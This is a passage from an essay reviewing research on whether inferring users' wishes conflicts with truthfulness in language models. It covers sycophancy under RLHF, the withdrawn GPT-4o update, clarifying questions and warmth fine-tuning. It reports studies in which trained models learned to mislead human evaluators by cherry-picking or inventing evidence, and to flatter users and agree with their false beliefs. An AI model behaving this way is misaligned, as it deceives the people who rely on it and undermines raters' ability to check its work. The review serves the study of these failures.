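| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and a tie was the most common result in all three datasets. In HH-RLHF, the preference is much stronger for valid factual claims than for the invalid claims in the table. But Chatbot Arena voters strongly favoured agreement with users who were wrong about a moral or personal matter, so premise 1 is true of some raters on some subjects.

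Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point out that a model trained on a dataset full of valid claims might learn to agree in general, because agreement would usually earn the reward. This could happen even if the raters judged every reply correctly.

### Errors that raters miss

There is better evidence that raters can't reliably check the truth. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used RLHF on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that answered questions about long passages. For each question, the model picked one of two answers and argued for it. The researchers gave 35 evaluators three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, too long to read properly in that time.

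Training the model made evaluators more likely to approve its answers but hardly changed how often the answers were correct. With a reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes, approval rose by 9.4 percentage points. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. With a reward model built from people's judgments of similar arguments, the evaluators' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance. The trained models cherry-picked or made up evidence.

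Wen and colleagues found much the same in programming, where students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. The model was rewarded in training for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had found that evaluators mostly wrote simple tests. Approval rose by 14.3 points, and again correctness barely improved.

These experiments support premise 2, but they have little to do with inferring users' wishes. The evaluators had no stake in either answer and earned more for judging correctly, so a model could learn to persuade them without inferring what users hope to hear.

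Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user stated one and asked for a comment. They compared a reply that convincingly agreed with replies that corrected the user. The reward model that Anthropic had used to train its chatbot Claude 2 scored the agreeing reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained the mistake, it usually scored higher than the agreeing reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also tended to choose the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

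The agreeing replies had an advantage because the researchers generated 4,096 candidates and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The 95% figure may also be partly due to how little information a bare correction contains. However, the crowdworkers had not stated the misconception themselves, and someone who believed it might find agreement even more appealing.

### When a false reply fits better

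Psychologists have built formal models of speakers who care about more than the truth, which help to show when premise 3 holds. In Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, Bob recites a poem and asks Ann how good it was. The poem deserves between zero and three hearts. Ann can call it terrible, bad, good or amazing, or say that it was not one of these. If it deserves *s* hearts, the value to her of saying *u* is

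*U*(*u*; *s*) = ω₁ ln *P*(*s* | *u*) + ω₂ E[*V* | *u*] + ω₃ ln *P*(φ | *u*) − *C*(*u*).

*P*(*s* | *u*) is the probability Bob gives to the true rating after hearing Ann's remark, so the first term measures how well she informs him. E[*V* | *u*] is the number of hearts he will think he deserves, on average, so the second term measures how good she makes him feel. In the third term, φ is the balance of honesty and kindness she wants Bob to see in her, and *P*(φ | *u*) is the probability he gives to that balance after hearing her. *C*(*u*) is a small penalty for longer remarks, and the ωs are weights. Ann chooses each remark with a probability proportional to exp(α*U*), where a larger α means she picks the best remark more reliably.

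Only the first term depends on how good the poem is. Kindness favours "amazing" whether the poem deserves three hearts or none.

Take a simpler speaker who gives weight *h* to informing Bob and 1 − *h* to pleasing him, and ignore the other terms. The poem deserves no hearts. Suppose that "terrible" would make Bob 90% sure of this, and leave him expecting 0.1 hearts on average. "Amazing" would make him 1% sure of it and leave him expecting 2.8. (These figures are invented.) Then:

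- "terrible" is worth *h* ln 0.9 + (1 − *h*) × 0.1
- "amazing" is worth *h* ln 0.01 + (1 − *h*) × 2.8.

The lie scores higher whenever *h* is below 0.375. In this model, truth and kindness conflict only when the truth is unwelcome. If the poem deserved three hearts, "amazing" would score higher on both terms.

Even then, people often avoid an outright lie. Yoon and colleagues show that a speaker who wants to seem both honest and kind favours indirect remarks, such as "not amazing". Calling a terrible poem "not amazing" is true, but it tells Bob less than he asked for. A chatbot that learned the same habit would be less informative, and a test that counted only false statements would not detect the change.

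False remarks can also be useful in a practical way. Liu, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?*, use a model that Sumers and colleagues had developed in 2023 to study truthfulness and relevance in people. A tour guide says one thing about mushrooms, such as "Spots are +1", and a tourist then picks one mushroom out of three. The guide's utility is

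*U* = λ × helpfulness + (1 − λ) × honesty.

A remark scores 1 for honesty if it is true and −1 if it is false. Helpfulness is the average value of what the tourist then picks.

A lie can sometimes help the tourist. Suppose one of the three mushrooms is spotted and worth 1, and the others are worth nothing. The tourist knows only what the guide tells her, and she picks each mushroom with a probability proportional to exp(the value she expects). After the true remark "Spots are +1", she picks the spotted one 58% of the time. After the false remark "Spots are +2", she picks it 79% of the time, because the exaggeration compensates for her unreliable choices. But the penalty for lying is large here, so the exaggeration has the higher utility only if λ is above about 0.90.

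A true remark can also do harm. Liu and colleagues describe a mushroom that is blue, worth −2, and spotted, worth +1, for a total of −1. The remark that spots are worth +1 is true, but it draws the tourist towards this mushroom. The stonewalling reply about the ferry is also true but harmful.

Both models support premise 3 for some cases, but "a good fit" has a different meaning in each. Ann's lie pleases Bob and leaves him with a false belief, and the agreeable reply about the ferry is similar. The guide's exaggeration, however, gets the tourist a better mushroom.

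### A worked example

The next example uses invented numbers to show how the premises work together. Suppose that a reply's reward is

*w* × fit + (1 − *w*) × perceived truth,

where *w* is the weight on fitting the user's wish. *The alignment model of indirect communication* describes a similar weighted sum for human speakers, with informativeness in place of perceived truth. An agreeable false reply has a fit of 0.9 and a true correction has a fit of 0.5. Perceived truth is 1 if the rater takes the reply to be true and 0 if not.

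If the rater checks perfectly, the false reply earns 0.9*w* and the correction earns 0.5*w* + (1 − *w*), or 1 − 0.5*w*. The false reply scores higher when 1.4*w* > 1, or when *w* is above about 0.71.

Now suppose the rater catches falsehoods only 20% of the time. The false reply passes as true the other 80% of the time, so its average perceived truth is 0.8. It scores 0.9*w* + 0.8(1 − *w*), or 0.8 + 0.1*w*, while the correction still scores 1 − 0.5*w*. The false reply now scores higher once *w* exceeds one third.

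In general, if the rater catches a share *c* of falsehoods and the false reply's advantage in fit is *d*, the false reply wins when

*w* > *c* / (*c* + *d*).

With *d* at 0.4, the threshold is 0.56 if the rater catches half of all falsehoods. If the rater catches none, it is zero, and any weight on fit favours the false reply. If the rater also rejects a share *f* of true replies, *c* becomes *c* − *f*, so a rater who rejects true and false replies at the same rate gives the same threshold as one who accepts every reply.

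Training can also lower the threshold as it goes on. In one of Wen and colleagues' experiments, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%, so the share they caught fell from 59% to 35%. If we put those figures into the formula and ignore true answers that evaluators rejected, the threshold would fall from 0.60 to 0.47.

Treating fit as a single number is a simplification. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, prompted a model to agree with users out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. The replies were hard to tell apart, but the model's internal activity differed clearly across the three cases. Two replies with the same fit might therefore need different remedies.

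### What training does in practice

The conclusion of the argument is that training favours false replies that fit the wish. The evidence on this is mixed.

Sharma and colleagues tested in two ways whether optimizing for a reward model's score increases sycophancy. First they had a version of Claude write up to 32 replies to each prompt, and kept the one that Claude 2's reward model scored highest. This reduced two kinds of sycophancy, namely changing an answer to suit the user's beliefs and repeating the user's mistakes. They then tracked Claude 2 through reinforcement learning, during which it more often repeated users' mistakes and praised work that the user liked. Claude 2 already showed some sycophancy when the reinforcement learning began.

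In the mushroom game, Liu and colleagues tested Llama 2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B before and after RLHF, and both models became more truthful and more helpful. The researchers also tested cases where the model had to either make a remark or stay silent, and neither choice was both honest and helpful. In those cases, the original models favoured helpfulness, and RLHF made them more balanced. This counts against a general conflict, though the tourist had no mistaken belief for the model to agree with.

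However, the same study contains some of the most relevant evidence for the conflict view. When the researchers had models reason before choosing a remark, most made more false remarks, and far more of these were helpful. The fitted value of λ rose from 0.68 to 0.90 for the chat version of Llama 2, and from 0.50 to 0.85 for the instruction-tuned Mixtral. The reasoning focused on what would help the tourist, which is close to intention modelling, but it came from a change in the prompt, with no new training. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo stayed truthful throughout and were generally helpful too, so a capable enough speaker could usually find a true remark that helped.

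In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) applied Yoon and colleagues' model of politeness to language models. They described a speaker who had to comment on someone's cake, poem or presentation, and gave the speaker's real opinion as a number of stars. The language model chose the speaker's comment from the same eight remarks. The researchers then worked out which weights best explained its choices.

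To study training, they fine-tuned two small models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, separately on two preference datasets, HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. UltraFeedback is synthetic and designed to reward truthfulness, honesty and following instructions. They used either DPO or PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, which gave eight combinations of model, dataset and method.

Training on UltraFeedback led to a higher weight on informing the listener, and training on HH-RLHF led to a higher weight on making the listener feel good. Most of the change came in the first quarter of training. The choice between DPO and PPO made little difference, perhaps because the reward model for PPO had been trained on parts of both datasets. The starting model mattered more than the dataset or the method. Qwen had a higher weight on informing than Llama, whichever dataset was used.

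So preference training doesn't always shift the balance in the same direction, and the result depends partly on what the raters were asked to value. Murthy and colleagues trained models on general preferences rather than on inferring intentions, and didn't measure factual accuracy. The models already had the cake's star rating, and the test measured how openly they conveyed it.

They also found that commercial models with a small reasoning budget favoured appearing informative over appearing kind more than versions without reasoning did. This seems to conflict with the effect of reasoning in the mushroom game, but the tasks differ. A false remark in the mushroom game gets the tourist a better mushroom, while a false remark about a cake only spares someone's feelings. The models that reasoned about cakes were also newer and built for reasoning.

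Developers increasingly use language models as raters, and the wording of a rater's instructions can lead it to reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write scoring rules for values such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The rules for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to score well under each set of rules, and another copy under rules that put the opposite value first.

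After 1,000 steps, the models trained for these values agreed when they shouldn't have in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for the opposite rules and 37.9% for neutral ones. The gap had been only 0.3 points after 10 steps, so it grew with training. It was still small, and the researchers had picked 20 values that seemed likely to cause it. When they picked 20 at random, the effect went in both directions. (Adding a description of the user to the prompt had a larger effect than any of this.)

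### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Its account of what went wrong resembles the argument in the four premises. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies.

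OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, including this one, had together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". User feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies, so it had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. In the worked example, these changes correspond to an unintended increase in *w*.

OpenAI's checks before release didn't catch the problem. Scores on its standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, and it went ahead. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. OpenAI's *Sycophancy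 in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement about the withdrawal, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

This is good evidence that people's approval can mislead a developer, since the users who tried the model approved of it too. It is weaker evidence about factuality, because the behaviour OpenAI described was mostly flattery, validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions, and OpenAI did not report in either statement how often the model got facts wrong. OpenAI had also changed several things at once, so its explanation is an informed guess rather than the result of a controlled experiment.

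### A fault in the scoring

The strongest objection to the conflict view is that these problems come from scoring. A model that knows what a user wants can use that knowledge to correct her or to flatter her, and it learns to do whichever earns the higher score. If raters caught falsehoods and gave truth enough weight, the model would use the same knowledge to correct her more effectively.

Sharma and colleagues found some direct support for this. Before each conversation that Claude 2's reward model scored, they added a short exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. Replies chosen this way were consistently less sycophantic, without any further training of the reward model. They also tried an ideal scorer that always preferred truthful replies. For the hardest misconceptions, they took 4,096 replies from a model told to be sycophantic and had each scorer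 choose the best. The choice was sycophantic about 75% of the time with the ordinary reward model and about 25% with the ideal one. In the remaining cases there was presumably no truthful reply to choose, so better scoring alone would not have prevented a sycophantic choice.

The result also depends on when the replies are scored. The agreeable reply about the ferry might score 0.9 for fit on Saturday, but only 0.1 on Sunday night, when the user is stuck on the quay. The correction would then score higher at any value of *w*, even if the rater never checked a fact. OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction follows the same reasoning, but it will work less well when users never find out that the answer was wrong.

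I think the objection refutes the claim that the goals conflict in principle. But developers have to train models with the scoring they have, and better intention modelling could still make bad scoring more harmful. Suppose that raters catch 20% of falsehoods, and that training on intentions raises the fit of the agreeable but false reply from 0.9 to 0.98 while the correction stays at 0.5. The false reply then scores higher than the correction once *w* passes 0.29, a slightly lower threshold than before. But the training might also improve the correction, for example by teaching the model to mention that the last bus leaves at 21:40, so the user can keep her whole afternoon. If that raised the correction's fit to 0.8, the false reply wouldn't score higher until *w* passed 0.53.

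## The view that understanding the speaker makes answers more truthful

On this view, a model that is bad at understanding people will often mislead them even if it knows a lot, so training it to understand them should make its answers more truthful. For example, a chatbot with a perfect timetable can still mislead the user who asks about Sunday's last ferry if it doesn't notice her mistake, as in the stonewalling reply.

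Understanding speakers helps with more than misconceptions. A model must also work out which question the user is asking, because an answer that is true for one question can be false for another. When its information comes from other people, it must consider why they are saying it before deciding how much to trust them.

A model can correct a misconception without representing what the user believes, but only by luck, and only if the relevant facts are few enough to recite. For example, if a chatbot answered every travel question by reciting the whole timetable, a user who wrongly thought ferries ran on Sundays might notice that they run only from Monday to Saturday.

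### Asking or guessing

Suppose a user asks "What time does the football start tonight?" and there is a soccer match at 19:45 and an American football game at 20:20. A model can have both times right and still give her the wrong one if it guesses which game she means instead of asking.

Suppose acting on the right reading scores 1, acting on the wrong one scores −1, and asking first subtracts 0.3 because it takes up the user's time. If the model is 60% confident that she means soccer, guessing has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Asking has an expected score of 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, provided her reply makes clear what she means. At confidence *p*, guessing has an expected score of 2*p* − 1, which is more than 0.7 only when *p* is above 85%.

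The confidence the model needs before guessing depends on how bad a wrong reading is and how useful the user's reply would be. If a wrong reading is worth −4, the model should guess only when it is more than 94% sure. If a wrong reading keeps its original value but the reply would leave the model only 90% sure, asking is worth 0.5, and the model should guess when it is more than 75% sure.

All this assumes the model's confidence is accurate. A model that is 90% confident in readings that are right 60% of the time will guess, and score 0.2 when it could have scored 0.7. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) cites earlier findings that confidence tends to match accuracy in models that have only been pretrained, and that RLHF makes the match worse.

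They also suspect that ordinary preference data teach models not to ask. Annotators usually pick the better next reply without seeing what follows it, so they may prefer a complete answer that assumes one meaning to a clarifying question. In the calculation above, a rater who ignored what a question leads to would score asking at −0.3, and would score a guess higher whenever the model was more than 35% confident. Between 35% and 85% confidence, this rater would train the model to guess when it should ask.

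### Training models to ask

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues score each clarifying question by how the conversation turns out. The model writes six candidate questions for each ambiguous request. Simulated users, each with a different answer in mind, reply to every candidate, and a second model then answers each user. DPO trains the model to prefer the candidate that leads to the most users getting the answer they wanted.

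The researchers tested this on 1,960 factual questions, of which annotators had marked 1,172 as ambiguous. The scores below are F1, which here measures how well the answers that users received match the answers they expected:

| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, supervised fine-tuning | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
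| Always asks, DPO with an ordinary reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, DPO on how the conversation ends | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, DPO on how the conversation ends | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Scoring the outcome worked clearly better than scoring the question by itself. This is unusually direct evidence that understanding the speaker makes answers more truthful, because the training rewarded the model for finding out what each user meant and the test measured whether the user got the right answer.

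However, the measured gain probably overstates how much asking would help with real users. GPT-4 played the users in the test, and it could see the answer each user expected. The researchers threw out replies that contained the answer, but the remaining replies could still hint at it in ways that a real user who doesn't know the answer couldn't. Asking also raised Llama 2's score on unambiguous questions, from 25.4 to 38.3. Zhang and colleagues take this to show that clarifying questions help a model recover correct answers in general, but hints could also explain it.

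The models also learned what to ask better than when to ask. The Llama 2 version that could choose whether to ask a clarifying question did so in 56% of cases. Its choices matched the annotators' labels of ambiguous and unambiguous questions 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for asking at random at the same rate. It did better, at 61.9% against 55.4%, on a measure that also considered whether its direct answer would have been right.

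Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, studied the decision to ask or answer in a simpler setting. They used shopping dialogues in which a user might ask the size of "that jacket" in a room full of jackets. The model had to identify the item, and could first ask up to three questions about details such as brand, price or position. It scored 1 for a correct choice and −1 for a wrong one, and lost 0.1 for each question. If one question would be enough to identify the item, guessing scores higher on average only when the model's guess is more than 95% likely to be right.

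Without extra training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct asked a question in 51.9% of the cases that didn't need one and failed to ask in 73.9% of the cases that did. Most of its questions were offers of further help. In one case, the user could have meant several pairs of jeans, but the model quoted a price of $139.99 and offered to put "them" in the cart. It picked the right item 78.2% of the time, slightly less often than when the researchers told it to answer immediately.

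The researchers then fine-tuned the model to imitate a program that knew the right item and always asked the question that best narrowed the choice. Accuracy rose to 99.0%. Before training, the model had answered 52.0% of the ambiguous requests wrongly without asking a question, and afterwards it never did. Further training with two existing reinforcement learning methods, GRPO and ArCHer, made the results slightly worse. The researchers' own method, BACE, keeps the fine-tuned model fixed and trains only a small component that chooses between the question and the answer the model proposes. BACE reached 99.2% accuracy, and most of its advantage over the other reinforcement learning methods was on requests that needed two or more questions.

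These scores are so high partly because the task supplied information that a real chatbot would lack. The model received a list of the items the user might mean, which had only one entry when the request was clear, and the scripted user answered every question exactly. After fine-tuning on just 150 dialogues, the model was already almost perfect at deciding whether to ask, although its accuracy was only 86.7% because it still handled the harder cases badly. So deciding whether to ask is easy to learn when the possible meanings are supplied, but a real chatbot has to work them out itself, which is most of the difficulty.

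*SpeakRL* (2025) trains the same skill with reinforcement learning on 25,000 synthetic conversations, rewarding both the timing and the content of the model's questions. It reports more completed tasks in shorter dialogues. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (Saparina and Lapata, 2025) avoids the extra turn by training a model to list the possible readings with an answer to each, so the football fan would get both starting times. Its reward favours covering every valid answer when a request is ambiguous, and penalises spurious alternatives when it is clear. This seems the better choice when there are two or three readings, but a list of twenty would be too long.

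Little of this seems to have reached the chatbots people use. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) describes clarifying behaviour as still rare in practice, and adds that a request that confuses one listener may be clear to another.

### Judging a source's motives

A chatbot that answers from web pages has to understand the people who wrote those pages as well as its user. If it repeats an advert's claim that a vitamin powder boosts immunity, its reply is faithful to the advert but may well be false. Thinking about why the advertiser made the claim might help the chatbot recognize this.

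Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, tested whether existing models do this without further training. In the first of three experiments, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimated how many more blue dots than yellow dots a noisy picture contained. Each model then saw a number from another player, who had worked on an easier picture with the same answer. The number was either that player's advice or the player's own answer, secretly observed. Like people, both models moved their estimates further towards the secretly observed answer than towards advice, which the other player might have slanted. They also gave the number more weight when they shared the reward with that player.

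Reasoning step by step made the models rely more on the other player's number overall. In three of four conditions they moved more than 60% of the way towards it, while people moved about 35%.

The second experiment compared the models with a mathematical account of how a sensible listener treats advice. In this account, the value that speakers see in an outcome is

*R* = λ*R*ₗ + (1 − λ)*R*ₛ,

where *R*ₗ is what the listener gets out of it, *R*ₛ is what the speaker gets, and λ runs from 0 for a purely selfish speaker to 1 for a purely altruistic one. The speaker chooses each remark with a probability proportional to exp(β*R*), and the listener reasons backwards from the remark to how good the product is likely to be.

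For example, suppose a product is equally likely to be good (worth 1 to the buyer) or bad (worth −1). The speaker either recommends it, in which case the listener buys it, or keeps quiet, in which case nobody gains anything. Set β to 2. These numbers are invented, but they show how the account works:

- A friend has λ = 0.9 and earns no commission. She would recommend a good product 86% of the time and a bad one 14% of the time, so her recommendation raises the chance that the product is good from 50% to 86%.
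- A stranger has λ = 0.2 and earns a commission worth 1. He would recommend a good product 88% of the time and a bad one 77% of the time, so his recommendation raises the chance only to 53%.

Wu and colleagues described recommendations about money, property and medicine from four kinds of people, from a stranger to a lover, who stood to earn between nothing and $1,000. They asked each model how much it trusted the speaker, how attractive the payment was and how good the product seemed, then measured how well the first two answers predicted the product ratings. The correlation was 0.91 for GPT-4o and between 0.79 and 0.88 for Llama 3.3-70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

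The three reasoning models did worse. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini scored about 0.7, and DeepSeek-R1 averaged 0.33. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.79 when the recommendation was addressed to the model itself, but −0.14 when it was helping a user who had received one, which is the situation chatbots are usually in.

The third experiment used transcripts of 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos, with the brand names removed. The correlations fell to between −0.01 and 0.19 for the three models tested. When the researchers added a sentence telling the models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives, the correlations rose for all twelve combinations of model and prompt, but the highest was only 0.31. Even with the added sentence, the models generally did better on short transcripts than on long ones, which suggests that other details interfere with their use of information about the motive.

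The correlation measures whether a model's opinions are consistent with one another, not whether the products were good. A low score might also mean that the model was sensibly using other information in the transcript, such as a detailed product description, and the researchers leave this possibility open. Still, a model that notices a paid promotion but rates the product about the same as it otherwise would is not protecting its user from false claims. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may do better.

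### Better conversation and fewer inventions

If the two goals support each other, it should be possible to make a model's replies both more faithful and better as conversation. Dziri and colleagues tried this in 2022 with FaithDial, starting from a dataset called Wizard of Wikipedia. In that dataset, one person, the "wizard", chats with another while looking at passages from Wikipedia. The wizards often ignored the passages and made up details about their own lives. About 71% of their responses contained claims that the passage did not support, and 21% were faithful.

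Ten trained workers edited 85% of the wizard's responses. They replaced unsupported claims with information from the passage, in their own words. Where the passage didn't answer the question, they had the wizard admit this and offer related information. They also rewrote responses that were faithful but ignored what the other person wanted, so the edits trained models to be responsive as well as faithful. The workers also edited 28% of the other person's lines, which no longer made sense after these changes. In a check of 500 edited responses, 94.4% were faithful.

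The researchers fine-tuned Google's T5 language model on each version of the data. Human raters found unsupported claims in 55.8% of responses from the model trained on the original conversations, compared with 23.2% for the model trained on the edited ones. Adding a method that trained the model to distinguish faithful responses from altered ones reduced this to 19.9%. When asked whether it had considered becoming a paramedic, one model trained on the original data replied that it was a nurse. The best model trained on the edited data replied that it was a bot and couldn't be a paramedic, then described the job.

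On a scale from 1 to 4, the replies' average rating also rose from 2.97 to 3.63 for cooperativeness and from 1.72 to 2.33 for engagement. But raters scored only the replies they had already judged faithful, so the comparison leaves out the invented replies, some of which people might have enjoyed.

The improvement also depended on how the researchers tried to make the model faithful. One version of T5 used control labels that steered it towards an objective tone and the wording of the source. Trained on the edited data, it made slightly fewer unsupported claims than plain T5 but scored only 2.55 for cooperativeness.

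On two other datasets, TopicalChat and CMU-DoG (conversations about films), the FaithDial model gave fewer unsupported replies than models trained on those datasets. The rate was 41.0% instead of 71.4% on TopicalChat, and 48.4% instead of 68.4% on CMU-DoG. The FaithDial model scored lower for cooperativeness on both, with 3.07 against 3.53 on TopicalChat and 3.29 against 3.43 on CMU-DoG. Its engagement score was lower on TopicalChat but higher on CMU-DoG, at 2.14 against 1.57, although the paper's text describes it as lower on both.

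T5 is now a very old model, so these figures are mainly of historical interest. Yang, Si and Lin (2025), in *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models*, ran six newer models on FaithDial's conversations. When each model always chose the most probable next token, an automatic judge rated between 87% and 92% of the replies faithful. A second automatic measure scored the same replies much lower, so these percentages can't be reliably compared with the human ratings from 2022.

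Yang and colleagues found a trade-off between faithfulness and what they call expressiveness, which includes responding to the other person and using varied, natural wording. A faithful model tended to copy its source. In one of their examples, a basketball fan asks whether the chatbot knew that Stephen Curry has a brother, and it replies with a list of events from the brother's career. Adding randomness to the choice of words made Llama 2 7B's vocabulary more varied but reduced the share of its replies that were faithful from 86.9% to 75.3%. For the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, the same change reduced that share by only 0.3 percentage points.

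They then reduced the trade-off without any training. Their method runs the model twice for each token, once with the source and once without it, then blends the two predictions. It relies more on the source when the predictions disagree or when the model is unsure without it. With Llama 2 7B, this raised the share of faithful replies to 90.8% and made the wording more varied, and human raters found the replies more natural than the ordinary ones. So at least some of the conflict comes from how a model picks its words, and developers can reduce it without giving up either goal.

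However, newer models aren't reliably faithful in every setting. *HalluLens* (2025) describes a benchmark in which the source contradicts well-known facts. Models often relied on common knowledge instead of the source, and recent models were not necessarily better.

### Knowing that someone is wrong and telling them

A chatbot that can model a speaker is not necessarily inclined to correct her, and several of these experiments show how large the gap between ability and inclination can be. Wu and colleagues' models took account of motives in short stories but largely failed to do so with real adverts. A one-sentence reminder made up part of the difference, so the models evidently had some ability they weren't using. Models also often leave false presuppositions unchallenged when they answer questions.

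This objection refutes the claim that understanding is enough to make a model truthful, but not the more modest claim that understanding makes training for truthfulness work better. Zhang and colleagues' models learned to ask clarifying questions because the training rewarded the answer that the user eventually received. But training can only reinforce questions the model is able to write. A model that couldn't tell the two meanings of "football" apart wouldn't write a question that separated the soccer fans from the others. Where models could also answer directly, the researchers broke ties in favour of the direct answer, so such a model would have learned to guess.

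Reinforcement learning on the ferry question would run into the same problem, even if the developer scored the replies on Sunday night. Training can make the correction more common if the model already notices her mistake sometimes, but a model that never notices it will hardly ever produce the correction, so there is almost nothing to reward.

Supervised fine-tuning can avoid this by providing already written corrections as examples. But a model that learns to copy them without learning to detect the mistaken belief may start correcting people who are right. For instance, it may tell someone who asks about Tuesday's last ferry that there isn't one when there is.

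## The view that training data, not the goal, causes the loss

On the third view, most of the losses that researchers blame on social goals come from training examples that are bad or too unlike the questions the model later has to answer. For example, a model that copies written corrections can end up correcting people who are right. The examples cause this error, since understanding people doesn't require correcting them when they are right. Much of the dispute is about an experiment that trained models to sound warm.

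### Warmer and less accurate

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) fine-tuned five models, ranging from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o, to sound warmer. They reported that the warmer models had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals and agreed more often with users' false beliefs.

The training examples came from ShareGPT, a public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. The researchers chose 1,617 conversations, balanced across types such as factual questions, creative writing and requests for advice. They then told GPT-4o to rewrite the 3,667 replies to sound more caring and informal without changing the facts, and compared 50 of the new replies with the originals to check this.

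The researchers tested each model before and after training on 500 questions from each of three collections: TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and MedQA (medicine). They also used 125 prompts meant to get the model to spread disinformation. On average, error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on general knowledge. All four averages are below 10, so the range of 10 to 30 in the paper's summary must describe particular models or conditions. The gap in error rates between warm and original models was wider when users said they were sad (11.9 points) or suggested a wrong answer (11 points).

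Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) reported almost the same figures in their preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, but drew firmer conclusions than in the published version. The published title replaces "makes them less reliable" with "can reduce accuracy". In the press release, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) made a bolder claim than in either version, writing that warmth made chatbots "up to 30% less accurate".

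The researchers also checked whether something other than warmth caused the increase in errors. Scores on standard tests of knowledge and maths barely changed, except that Llama-3.1-8B lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. Warm replies were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the average increase in errors from 7.43 points to 6.99. In the most important check, the researchers trained the three largest models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style, which was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. These models' error rates rose by at most 3 points and fell by as much as 13, depending on the model and the condition. So fine-tuning on these conversations didn't by itself cause the increase in errors, at least in the larger models.

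But warmth is a tone, and a model can adopt it without working out what anyone means. The training didn't teach the models to infer more about their users, and what the user wanted to know was plain from the test questions. Someone who feels low and asks whether the Earth is flat, adding that she thinks it is, presumably wants to find out, so a warm model that agrees with her has arguably misread her. The experiment therefore can't show whether intention modelling makes models less accurate. It is still a reason to test for this, because a change of style was enough to cause errors that standard tests didn't detect, and example replies that show sensitivity to what users want may well be warm too.

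### The same conversations without the warmth

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argued that the preprint lacked a necessary control, namely a model trained on the same conversations with no change of tone. They rebuilt the ShareGPT dataset on a larger scale, with 15,870 conversations, and fine-tuned three models of about 8 billion parameters on it. One version of the data kept ChatGPT's original replies, and another had warm rewrites based on Ibrahim and colleagues' instructions. The table shows how much each model's score changed, on a scale from 0 to 1:

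| Test | Llama, original tone | Llama, warm | Qwen, original tone | Qwen, warm | DeepSeek, original tone | DeepSeek, warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths) | −0.14 | +0.02 | +0.01 | −0.03 | −0.27 | −0.23 |
| TruthfulQA | −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.06 | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| MASK (honesty) | −0.16 | −0.08 | +0.32 | +0.34 | −0.26 | −0.11 |
| TriviaQA | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.05 | −0.09 | −0.14 | −0.05 |

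MASK compares a model's output under pressure with its answers when asked separately what it believes. Here the pressure was a request for disinformation, such as a persuasive article claiming the 1969 moon landing was a hoax.

After training that kept the original tone, Llama's scores fell by 0.14 on maths, 0.09 on TruthfulQA and 0.16 on honesty. The warm version did better than the original-tone version in eight of twelve comparisons and worse in three. Comparing only the warm models with the untrained ones would have made warmth appear to cause losses that also occurred without it.

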